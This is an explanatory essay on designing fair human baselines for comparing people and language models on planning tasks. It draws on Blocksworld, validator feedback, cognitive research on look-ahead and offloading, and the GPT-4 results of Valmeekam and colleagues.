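# Choosing fair human baselines for AI planning when revision and tools are allowed

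## What a comparison of human and AI planning measures

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For decades researchers wrote special-purpose search programs to do it. More recently they have given planning problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text and so can generate a plan. Papers often report that these models plan better or worse than people. Such reports compare a model's score with the score of a particular group of people on the same problems. The meaning of the comparison depends a good deal on whether those people had paper, how long they could take, and whether anyone told them that their first plan was wrong.

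### A planning task with three blocks

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions. The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose there are three blocks, with C on top of A and B alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner has one hand, which holds one block at a time, and four kinds of move: pick up a block from the table, put down a block, unstack a block from another, and stack a block on another. The planner can lift a block or build on it only if it is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it.

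Six steps solve the problem.

| Step | Action | What must hold first | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | C is on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
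| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and the tower is complete |

A plan that starts with "pick up A" breaks a rule immediately because C is on top of A. A subtler mistake is to work on the two parts of the goal in the order they appear, by moving C out of the way and then putting A on B. The four steps this takes are all legal, but the planner then has to take A off B before it can put B on C.

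*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal definition of planning. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment, such as "block A is clear". Each action *a* has preconditions, a list add(*a*) of facts it makes true, and a list del(*a*) of facts it makes false. If all preconditions hold in state *s*, the action can run, and the new state is *s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). For example, picking up block A requires that A is clear, that A is on the table and that the hand is empty. It deletes those three facts and adds "the hand holds A". A plan is valid if every action can run in its turn and the goal holds in the final state.

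Checking a plan is therefore mechanical, and a program that does it is called a validator. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the validator that Valmeekam and colleagues later used on language models. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more verbose mode names the actions that failed, and another lists the conditions that a repair would have to make true. For the plan that opens with "pick up A", a full message would state that step 1 has an unmet precondition, "A is clear". For the four-step plan, it would state that the goal "B is on C" is unmet. A planner who sees only "invalid" still has to find the error, so two planners who both received feedback may have had quite different amounts of help.

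### The terms of the comparison

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions, used for comparison with a model's score. Reports often omit these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark entries for models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 report a human baseline, and only one states a time constraint for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the time they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

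A single-pass output is one plan submitted without outside feedback or later correction, though it may follow private drafts. A person may discard several drafts before submitting one, and a model may try out and reject plans in its reasoning tokens, the text it writes for its own use before answering. Revision means changing a plan after checking it or receiving feedback, and it can happen in these private drafts as well as between submissions.

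An external aid is anything outside the head or the model that helps with planning, such as paper, notes, a calculator, code or a search program. A model usually gets access to such aids through a harness, the software around it that controls its input, memory and tools between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of the state and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The same model can submit one unchecked plan in one harness and draft, test and repair plans in another, so a score measures the model and harness together.

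The term "one-shot" is often confusing because it ordinarily means one try, while in machine learning a "one-shot" prompt contains one solved example and a "zero-shot" prompt contains none. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 both kinds of prompt in their main test, and the model had a single try at each problem either way. "One-example prompt" is a clearer name for the prompt, and "single-pass output" is clearer for the single try.

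### Three claims that a score might support

Researchers compare people with models for different reasons, and a baseline that serves one of them can be useless for another.

Some comparisons measure what a mind or a model can do unaided, such as how far ahead each can look before losing track. These require people to work without paper and models to work without tools. Other comparisons measure how well a person or a system does a job with its normal aids. Someone deciding who or what should do the work needs this kind of comparison, and taking away the aids would defeat its purpose. A third kind measures how efficiently each learns an unfamiliar task, based on the amount of practice or the number of examples needed to reach a given score.

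A human baseline can mislead when the tools planners are allowed don't match the ability being measured. Howey and colleagues used VAL in work on operations planning for the Mars lander Beagle 2. The human planner wrote a plan, VAL simulated it and gave advice on what was wrong, and the planner tried again. Among other things, the plan had to keep the battery's charge from dropping below a critical level as solar power raised it and each activity lowered it. The power model was a system of differential equations. Scoring these planners on what they could do in their heads, without software or paper, would give a fair baseline for unaided planning. But that score would be almost no evidence of how well people plan a space mission, and a model that beat it would not have shown that it could do the planners' job. Conversely, a score that planners reached with VAL would overstate what they can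 do unaided, because it would partly reflect VAL's advice.

Learning should be measured separately. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, cites a visual puzzle in which the solver judges whether two shapes are the same. People needed six examples, while the best image-recognition network of its type was still not significantly above chance after a million. That was an older kind of system, but Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews research on language models and finds that they are still mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalizing in reasoning tasks. They could still be better than people at many tasks they have already learned.

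Even within one experiment, the result of comparing humans with AI can depend on which phase researchers measure. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro all outscored people on average during the learning phase. On the test that followed, the scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B dropped significantly, while people's scores changed much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a near-perfect score on the part of the test that resembled its practice and came close to the human level on the part that did not.

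### Performance and competence

When a model fails at a planning task that people manage, Firestone cautions against concluding that it cannot plan. The argument draws on a distinction that linguists and psychologists have used for decades between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. English speakers know how clauses fit together but still lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses, because their memory is limited. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. This suggests that they do expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands.

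Firestone proposes that comparisons between humans and machines follow what comparative psychologists call species-fair comparison. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on people, or, where neither makes sense, give each a version of the task that suits it. The examples come from image recognition. In one, people who could use only an image classifier's labels for meaningless-looking patterns agreed with its bizarre answers more often than chance would predict. In planning, researchers might cap the text a model can write for itself or forbid human participants to use paper.

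The best-known correction of this sort for language models concerns grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test on two versions of another model, Chinchilla, with a few example sentences in the prompt. According to Lappin, the smaller version needed only two examples to do at least as well as people, and the larger one outperformed them on almost all the structures. Lakretz and colleagues had tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so the change of model may explain part of the improvement. Even so, because the people in the first comparison had help that the models lacked, the models' low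 scores were weak evidence that they did not know the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for causes of failure that lie outside the ability being tested. One such factor is a demanding answer format. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding formats lowered scores, most of all for models that were small or had little training. Limited computation is another auxiliary factor. The same model can fail a problem when given few reasoning tokens and solve it when given more, much as a student who cannot do a sum mentally may be able to do it with pen and paper.

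A determined defender could use this argument to blame any failure on the test conditions. Firestone accepts that some differences are real and wants researchers to identify them by removing the conditions that could otherwise explain a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which made a missing ability the more likely explanation. Similar reasoning applies to the networks that failed the same-or-different puzzle, because they had the same two possible answers as people and human eyesight gave people no advantage.

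Good scores also need scrutiny, because a system can succeed without the competence the test is meant to detect. Valmeekam and colleagues checked for this by keeping the rules of Blocksworld but changing the words, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The two versions are identical to a conventional planning program. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, produced 210 correct plans out of 600 in the ordinary version and only one in the reworded version. The researchers concluded that it had been matching patterns rather than reasoning. This is plausible, but they collected human scores only for the ordinary version. People might also do worse when they have to "feast" one object from another, and without their scores it is hard to tell how much of the drop is specific to the model.

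Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. According to Buckner, researchers examine the machine's result closely but give little thought to how they chose and scored the human one. Measured human performance tends to be lower than people assume. Even on ordinary Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues picked partly for its simplicity, only 78% of participants produced a valid plan.

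### In the head or on paper

Much of the argument about language models concerns model-based planning, in which the planner simulates the effects of possible actions and chooses among them. One worry is that language models can do this only inefficiently, because they may have to write out each intermediate state as text before they can work out the next. In an online discussion, a reader asked whether people do this kind of planning in their heads or also rely on tools in much the same way.

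Most people could probably follow the six steps above in their heads, but with a dozen blocks many would start to draw. How far people can plan unaided is a question for experiments, but it already affects how to interpret a model's score, because it is unclear what the human equivalent of reasoning tokens is. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers and has to generate intermediate text. This text is like thinking in that the model can barely start such problems without it, but it is also like notes on paper, because it stays available while the model works on something else.

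A model that has the record may still not use it well. Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4 a solved example that gave the full state of the blocks before and after every move, and told it to do the same. It solved 214 of 600 problems, compared with 206 when given an ordinary example. Developers have since trained models specifically to use such text, so this result is a poor guide to current systems.

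Whether a model's reasoning tokens count as thought or as notes hardly matters when comparing how people and models do a job with their normal aids. It matters a great deal for claims about unaided ability. If the tokens count as thought, the fair baseline is a person with time to think and nothing to write on. If they count as notes, that person should have paper too, and a baseline collected without it will understate how well people plan.

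## How people plan with paper, tools and revision

How much a baseline without paper understates people's planning ability depends on how far they can plan in their heads. Psychologists have studied this mainly with puzzles and board games, because researchers can record every move. In the middle of a chess game, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side gives 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. Grandmasters search selectively and recognize familiar patterns. *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Chambers, 2006), a doctoral thesis that reviews decades of planning experiments, reports that grandmasters look further ahead than weaker players on average, but that their deepest lines are no deeper.

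Working memory, which briefly holds a small amount of information while a person uses it, also limits planning. Someone planning in their head has to remember an imagined position, the moves that led to it and the alternatives still to check. Chambers describes a 1999 experiment in which Phillips and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by giving people a second task alongside the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the solver moves colored discs between three pegs. People tended to make more unnecessary moves when the second task occupied their spatial memory or attention, though the effect was smaller than one might expect. They made fewer unnecessary moves when the second task only stopped them from rehearsing moves in words, possibly because talking themselves through the plan was a poor strategy.

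### How many moves ahead people look

The most detailed estimate comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Participants played a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

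Nobody can observe a player's thoughts, so the researchers built a model of how someone might choose a move and fitted it to each player's choices. The model gives each reachable position a rough score by counting patterns of pieces. It starts with the most promising move, considers the opponent's replies and assumes the opponent will choose the best one. It then updates its scores, extends the line of play that now scores highest and drops lines that score poorly. To reproduce human mistakes, it also ignores some patterns at random. Planning depth is the length of the best line the model has found when it stops.

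In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit, and the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves not used to fit it. A depth of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, best matched people's choices. This probably overestimates how far ahead people form a definite plan. Players reported looking less far ahead, and van Opheusden and colleagues note that the model plans only the first few moves concretely. The model also tends to keep searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers made it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell.

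Planning depth increases with practice. When 30 people played over five sessions, their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found the same two changes in 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games.

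People seem to plan less deeply in games they have never seen before. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) models an expert as searching about five moves deep, because that estimate comes from people with hours of experience. It contrasts this expert with an "intuitive gamer", who relies on quick, shallow simulation. A first-run baseline may therefore measure people when they plan least far ahead.

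Other methods give a wider range of numbers. Chambers tested people on the eight-puzzle, in which the solver slides eight tiles around a 3-by-3 frame. Participants could enter several moves in advance, and a scoreboard rewarded them for looking further ahead. Chambers also used water-jar problems, in which the solver pours water between jars of different sizes to reach target amounts. In 1999, Gilhooly and colleagues asked younger and older adults to plan Tower of London solutions aloud and counted how many moves deep their spoken plans went. In 1977, Jeffries and colleagues showed that a very simple model could reproduce people's performance on river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry two hostile groups across without one outnumbering the other.

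| Task | Estimated look-ahead | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-in-a-row | 4 to 6 | Moves by both players, in a model fitted to people's choices | van Opheusden and colleagues |
| Eight-puzzle, new starting position each time | About 4 | Moves planned in advance | Chambers |
| Eight-puzzle, same starting position each time | About 11 | Moves planned in advance | Chambers |
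| Water jars | About 4 | Moves planned in advance | Chambers |
| Tower of London, average age 21 | 6.0 | Depth of plans spoken aloud | Gilhooly and colleagues, in Chambers |
| Tower of London, average age 67 | 4.2 | Depth of plans spoken aloud | Gilhooly and colleagues, in Chambers |
| River crossing | 1 | Steps that a model needs to match people's performance | Jeffries and colleagues, in Chambers |

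The figure of 11 stands out, but people who start from the same position every time may be remembering a route they have already found. The river-crossing figure is low because a one-step model is enough to explain what people did. This doesn't prove that they never looked further, and earlier researchers explained performance on the same puzzle with plans of several steps.

Studies measure planning depth in different units. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) counts the gems that a person plans to collect on a grid, up to eight, and each gem may take several moves to reach. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) infers from people's eye movements whether they have planned a route through one, two, three or four goals before setting off. The claim that "people plan four steps ahead" therefore means little unless it defines a step. If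 a step is a single move, four to six steps seems a reasonable rough estimate for an unfamiliar puzzle with the current position in view.

People also don't always plan as far ahead as they can. Some of the gem problems need no planning, because going to the nearest gem each time works. In others, that habit leads to a dead end, so a person who plans equally far in both kinds will either waste effort on the first or fail at the second. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) argues that the time chess players spend on a move reflects how much they stand to gain from more thought. A shallow plan can therefore be sensible, and a test on which people plan only two moves ahead may not show how far they can plan.

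Deeper planning doesn't guarantee a better score. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, the participants looked further ahead but did not play better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more on the board, which canceled out the benefit.

### Putting the problem outside the head

People can get around these limits by offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as paper, to do part of the mental work. Someone with a pencil can draw the blocks in a Blocksworld problem, cross one out and redraw it in its new place. The drawing then shows which blocks are clear, so the planner doesn't have to work that out from memory. If the next move turns out to be impossible, the planner can go back to an earlier drawing and try something else.

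Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau (2017) tested this idea directly in *Planning in Action*, asking 100 people to plan the four days before a trip abroad. Participants chose from 28 activities, 16 relevant to the trip and 12 distractors. Each day had room for four, and some activities had to happen on a particular day or at a particular time. Half the participants got the activities on cards that they could move around. The other half got a printed list and had to keep their hands on the desk and tell the experimenter what they chose. Nobody had a time limit, although the instructions asked for both speed and accuracy.

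The cards let people change the problem as they worked on it. They could put related activities together and throw out the distractors. If they placed the activities with fixed times first, they could see the remaining gaps and look for something to fill them. They could rearrange the cards until they carried out the day's activities, but could not change that day afterward.

People with cards planned much more accurately. The researchers report an *F* statistic of 78.03 with 96 degrees of freedom, which implies a partial eta squared of 78.03 / (78.03 + 96), or about 0.45. This means the cards explain about 45% of the variation that remains after setting aside the experiment's other factors. The two groups differed by about 1.8 standard deviations, well above the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large. The card group also took less time per correct choice, by about one standard deviation,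 though some of that gap could be because the other group had to speak their choices.

The hands-down group could still see the full list throughout, along with a summary of what had to be done that week. They could not rearrange the list, and they did not have the board of completed activities on which the card group could check their progress. Taking away the list as well would presumably have lowered their scores further.

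People can also offload thinking without notes. In the video game Tetris, players turn and slide falling shapes so that they fit together at the bottom of the screen. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, observed that players often turn a shape on the screen instead of imagining it turned, because this is quicker, easier and more reliable. They distinguish such epistemic actions, which make the problem easier to think about, from pragmatic actions, which move the player toward the goal. Their earlier paper, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), drew on data from more than 30 people playing six games. Researchers dispute whether better players take more epistemic actions, but these actions are a problem for any test that counts moves. Turning a shape and turning it back would count as two useless moves, even though the player may have learned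 what they needed from them.

Aids help more with some problems than with others, and several experiments that Chambers reviews found less benefit than the card study. In 1980, Atwood, Masson and Polson found that showing people every state they could reach with their next move made no difference on water-jar problems. When the display also marked the states they had already visited, people needed significantly fewer moves, but still about five times the minimum. Ward found in 1993 that people took longer to start Tower of London problems that had more groups of linked subgoals, even when they could plan by moving the discs on a computer. They had no later moves to memorize at that point, so a shortage of memory is a poor explanation for the delay.

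These results may differ because the tasks are hard for different reasons. In the trip-planning task, people have to keep track of 28 activities and the times at which some of them must happen, and cards spare them much of that work. The state of a water-jar problem is only a few numbers, but they don't show which pour leads toward the goal. Paper would help a solver avoid returning to earlier states, but it wouldn't make the right move easier to spot. Many AI planning tasks are hard in both ways, so how much paper helps people should depend on how much of the difficulty comes from keeping track of things.

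### When moves are cheap, people plan less

Planning takes effort, so people have little reason to do it when mistakes are easy enough to correct. O'Hara and Payne tested this in 1998 by having some people press a single function key to make each move in the eight-puzzle, while others had to type a string of characters. *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011) reports that the people who typed paused longer between moves and solved the puzzles in significantly fewer moves. Chambers adds that they mentioned plans more often when thinking aloud. They also kept their advantage after switching to the easier controls, so the extra effort seems to have helped them learn a better way to solve the puzzle.

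Making moves harder to undo has a similar effect. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) made only the undo command harder to use in a puzzle that involves sliding and jumping pieces. People planned more and found shorter solutions. A delay after every move in the eight-puzzle had the same result, as did a delay in a task modeled on office administration.

A person who takes fewer moves may be looking further ahead or may just be choosing the next move more carefully. To separate the two, Chambers made people enter at least three moves at a time in the eight-puzzle. This did not improve their performance and may have harmed it. A scoreboard that rewarded looking ahead but let people decide when to do it worked better. People who used it solved problems in fewer moves and took no longer overall.

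Waldron and colleagues instead varied how easily people could look at the goal. In their first experiment, 36 students slid colored blocks around a 4-by-4 grid to match a target pattern. One group could always see the target, a second had to move the mouse over it to uncover it, and a third also had to wait 2.5 seconds for it to appear. The third group thought longer before their first move and made more moves per look at the target. In a second experiment, with another 36 students and a harder puzzle, the delay again led to more planning before acting.

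However, the number of moves they needed to solve the puzzles stayed the same in both experiments. Waldron and colleagues suggest that the students who planned ahead made mistakes because they had to remember more, and that these mistakes added about as many moves as trial and error did for the other students.

A test with free undo, then, measures how well people solve a problem by both planning and trying things out. If the test scores only whether they reach the goal, someone who planned every move gets the same score as someone who got there by trial and error. Counting moves gives more information. In the eight-puzzle, for example, a person might slide tile 8 and then tile 3, then slide tile 3 and tile 8 back. Those four moves leave the puzzle as it was. Chambers counts such sequences separately to see how much of a solution consists of moves that cancel out, which gives some indication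 of how much the person planned. Even this is ambiguous, because a move that a player makes and then reverses may have been an epistemic action.

In the Tower of London, the final score can be a poor measure of the plan behind it. In the study by Gilhooly and colleagues, younger adults made deeper and more accurate plans than older adults. But when they moved the discs, the two groups did not differ significantly in unnecessary moves on most of the later puzzles, although there was a modest difference across all 20 puzzles combined. Chambers explains that people could make up for a weak plan by looking at the discs as they moved them. Water-jar problems offer fewer clues of this kind. In a 2004 study by Delaney, Knowles and Ericsson, people told to plan a complete water-jar solution before starting needed fewer moves than people told only to use as few moves as possible.

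### Plans that people revise as they go

*A Cognitive Science Approach To Improving Planning* (Hayes-Roth, 1981) treats planning as something people do in advance. In everyday life, people often act before they finish deciding, and they don't decide in a neat order. In 1979, Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth had asked people to think aloud while planning a day of errands, including which errands to do, in what order and by what route.

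As Chambers describes the results, people moved between large and small decisions as opportunities occurred to them, rather than starting with a broad outline and filling in the details. Someone might notice, for instance, that two shops are on the same street, decide to visit them together and then have to rethink the whole afternoon. People also compared rival plans by running through them mentally. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth called this planning "opportunistic". The plans grew in clusters and could look chaotic at first, but became more efficient over time.

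Chambers cites a 2001 study by Rattermann and colleagues that compared people who fixed the full order of their actions early with people who left parts of it open. Planning time rose exponentially with the number of subgoals for the first group, but only linearly for the second. Children between 7 and 11 relied more on complete plans. Making adults commit to a full plan before they receive any new information could therefore prevent them from using a skill they have spent years developing.

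Waldron and colleagues found similar behavior when they analyzed what 18 participants said while solving the study's second puzzle. One participant, who could always see the target, planned once before moving and six times while moving. Another, who had to wait 2.5 seconds to see it, planned six times before moving and never while moving. On the same puzzle, this delay was enough to shift people from planning as they went to planning in advance.

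People with long experience of a task still rely on what is in front of them. Chambers describes a 1991 study in which Payne found that even heavy users of a text editor did not know exactly how it would respond to their commands, and got the information they needed from the screen as they worked. Robertson and Black found in 1986 that users of a word processor made short partial plans, carried them out and then paused, apparently to plan the next part. Asking such users for a complete list of commands without the screen would test something they hardly ever do, and experts might do badly at it.

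Professional planners also have knowledge that reduces the need for revision. In *Observing Machinists' Planning Methods*, Hayes studied how expert machinists plan the manufacture of metal parts. Unlike novices, the experts first look for conflicts between the goals of a job and then build a plan that avoids them. In the three-block problem, a novice may notice the conflict between the two parts of the goal only after stacking A too early, while an expert sees it at the start and builds the tower from the bottom.

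This evidence concerns machinists' knowledge and doesn't show how much they depend on drawings or other aids. The Beagle 2 planner's use of VAL is a clearer case of reliance on software. Experts may need fewer revisions than novices on a given job, but professional jobs are also much larger than puzzles. A timetable or a mission plan can have more constraints than even an expert could hold in mind.

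### When planning unaided is an artificial test

People can think about four moves ahead in an unfamiliar puzzle, and in ordinary life they make plans this short without writing anything down. Some longer planning is also done mentally by convention. A tournament chess player can see the current position but may not test moves on the board or write down possible continuations. In these cases, unaided people are a reasonable baseline, including when the aim is to measure how well people do the task in practice.

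It becomes harder to justify with longer plans. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 15 for four discs and 31 for five. Davies found in 2003 that people who planned before starting did better with four discs but not with five. That looks like a limit on what they could plan in their heads. But Chambers points out that they had only 15 seconds to plan and two minutes to finish, which is very little for 31 moves.

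The number of moves is an imperfect guide. Someone who knows the pattern behind the Tower of Hanoi can solve a long version by looking at the discs and working out one stage at a time. The trip-planning task had only 16 places to fill, yet being able to move the cards made a very large difference. The number of separate facts a planner must track at once may matter more than the length of the plan. If so, unaided planning would be most artificial for schedules, budgets and other tasks with many constraints, where people most often use lists, calendars and spreadsheets. Direct evidence for such tasks is limited, however. The trip-planning result came from a single study of 100 people with one set of activities.

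In most of the laboratory tasks, people also had more help than the word "unaided" suggests. Players of four-in-a-row could see the board, and people solving the eight-puzzle could see the tiles. They had to imagine future positions, but they could always look back at the current one. A planning problem in words can be harder. If the text describes only the starting state and the person has to submit a complete plan, the page doesn't show where the blocks are after the third move. Without notes, people taking such a test have no visible record of the current position, which most of these experiments provided, so it matters whether participants in the Blocksworld study had pen and paper.

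Aids can also change who performs best. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, participants who said they tended to plan far ahead did better in the hands-down group, but this habit made no difference in the group with cards. People who described themselves as less inclined to plan did worse with their hands down and better with the cards. These results were exploratory, and the statistical evidence for them was much weaker than for the main effect. If they hold up, an unaided test would lower everyone's score and also favor people who are good at planning in their heads. Using its top scorers as the human standard could leave out the people who plan best with ordinary tools.

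## The Blocksworld human baseline and what its participants were allowed

The 78% Blocksworld baseline comes from 50 people who were free to use pen and paper. Their instructions recommended, but did not require, having these ready to help them picture the blocks. They took part online, so some may have planned without them.

### Fifty people with one problem each

Valmeekam and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The study paid $8.12 an hour and took an estimated 25 to 35 minutes. Each person got one problem, picked at random from the set used to test GPT-4. The problems had three to five blocks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a later study that reused them, reports that they took between 2 and 16 steps to solve. Participants started with a bonus of 50 cents, which rose to a dollar if their plan was valid and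 dropped to zero if it was invalid.

An earlier version of the paper describes the procedure more fully. Participants read the rules and a solved example, then practiced on that example and could copy its solution. For the real problem, they wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it by choosing the closest match for each step from a list of actions. A program scored the translated plan, and Valmeekam and colleagues also read the written drafts to check for translation mistakes.

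Participants do not appear to have received any feedback from a validator. The appendix describes each stage of the interface, including the example and its solution, a page for writing the plan and a page for translating it. No stage told participants whether their plan worked, and they did not see the automatic scoring.

GPT-4 received the same English description of the rules and one solved example. The researchers ran it once on each problem at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely next piece of text instead of sampling at random.

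| Condition | People | GPT-4 with a one-example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | One per person, from the same set | All 600 |
| Solved example | One, which they also used for practice | One, in the prompt |
| External aids | Pen and paper, on the researchers' advice | None |
| Drafting | A free draft, then a translation into listed actions | A plan written straight out |
| Validator feedback | None described | None |
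| Scored submissions | One | One per problem |
| Reward for a valid plan | A bonus of $1 instead of nothing | None |
| Scoring | A program, plus a reading of the drafts | The validator VAL |
| Valid plans | 39 of 50 (78%) | 206 of 600 (34.3%) |

Most of the differences in conditions favored people. They could draw the blocks, fix a draft before translating it and practice with the interface, while GPT-4 had to write its plan with no room for notes. But these advantages probably don't explain much of the 44-point gap, because GPT-4 solved only eight more problems when it wrote out the state of the blocks at every move.

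The score counts any valid plan, however long. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark that grew out of this work, gives an example in which the orange block has to end up on the red one. The yellow block sits on the orange block and has to be moved first, so the task takes four steps. GPT-4 also moved the red block off the blue one unnecessarily, and the validator accepted its six-step plan. Of the 39 human participants with valid plans, 35 found an optimal one, meaning that no shorter plan exists, although nobody had asked them to.

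The 11 people who failed all submitted plans containing an action that the rules did not permit at that point. None submitted a legal plan that stopped short of the goal. GPT-4's plans often had problems beyond illegal actions. When the researchers rescored them under a relaxed version of Blocksworld, in which every action was possible at any time and no action made a fact false, about 39% still failed to reach the goal. The researchers did not rescore the human plans this way, so it is unclear how many would have passed.

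### GPT-4 with a validator

Valmeekam and colleagues then gave GPT-4 help that the participants never had. They took 50 of the Blocksworld problems it had failed and ran each plan through VAL. GPT-4 was told which step was illegal and which condition was unmet, or which parts of the goal were unmet, and then wrote a new plan, for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-4 eventually produced valid plans for 41 of the 50 problems (82%), after an average of 3.68 rounds of feedback. It recovered 35 of 50 in Logistics, where the planner moves packages by truck and airplane, but only five in the version of Blocksworld with misleading words. The paper prints one of the failures from that version in full. After several unsuccessful repairs, GPT-4 wrongly concluded that the goal was impossible, and it repeated this until the rounds ran out.

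The 82% covers only problems that GPT-4 had already failed, so it can't be set directly against the human score of 78%. A comparable figure has to include the problems that GPT-4 solved the first time:

0.343 + (0.657 × 0.82) ≈ 0.88

This total of about 88% is calculated from two of the study's results and assumes that the 50 problems were typical of all 394 that GPT-4 had failed. Valmeekam and colleagues do not report it. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 94%, with nearly all of the uncertainty coming from the small number of problems in the feedback experiment. The interval for the human score is 65% to 87%. GPT-4's estimated lead is 10 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in people's favor to 24 in GPT-4's.

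A more direct measurement gives the same total. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, generated 100 new Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 of them with a single plan and 88 when it could revise its plans using messages from VAL.

GPT-4 scored well below people when it had no validator and probably somewhat above them when it had one. The second result does not show that GPT-4 was the better planner, because the people had no validator and could submit only once. All 11 of their failed plans contained an illegal action, the type of error VAL reports. If just five of those people had fixed their plans, the human score would also have been 88%. If people had recovered at GPT-4's rate, it would have been about 96%. But few people would willingly revise a plan 15 times for a $1 bonus, so some might have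 given up.

Even a much less helpful message might have been enough. In the follow-up study, GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems (74%) when told only that its plan was invalid, and 43 of 50 (86%) when also told the first error. Listing every error did no better than giving only the first. With 50 problems in each condition, the difference between 74% and 86% could be due to chance, but both are far above the 40% it solved without feedback. Much of the benefit seems to come from being told that a plan has failed and getting another try.

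That information has to be reliable. When the researchers had GPT-4 check its own plans instead of using VAL, it solved only 55 of 100 problems and approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. People who check their own work on paper can make the same mistake, and the 11 participants who failed presumably thought their plans were valid.

### Who does the planning when a model gets help

Valmeekam and colleagues argue for testing models separately in an "autonomous" mode, where the model has to produce the plan alone, and in modes where it works with a person or program. They are concerned about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. A user who keeps pointing out flaws in a model's plan may end up doing the planning, even though the model writes the final version.

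They consider an automatic validator safe from this problem because it applies the rules mechanically. That seems right for hints about the solution, since VAL contains no information about what a good plan would look like. But it tracks where every block is after each step, which is one of the main things a planner in Blocksworld has to get right. The 88% is best read as the score of GPT-4 and VAL together.

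Another experiment in the study is a clearer argument for separate modes. The researchers passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planning program that starts with a draft and repairs it step by step. Every resulting plan was valid. This perfect score is no evidence that GPT-4 can plan, because LPG can also start from an empty draft. The amount of work that GPT-4 saved LPG is more informative. On Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 starting from nothing and about 20 starting from a random plan, so GPT-4's failed plans evidently contained something useful.

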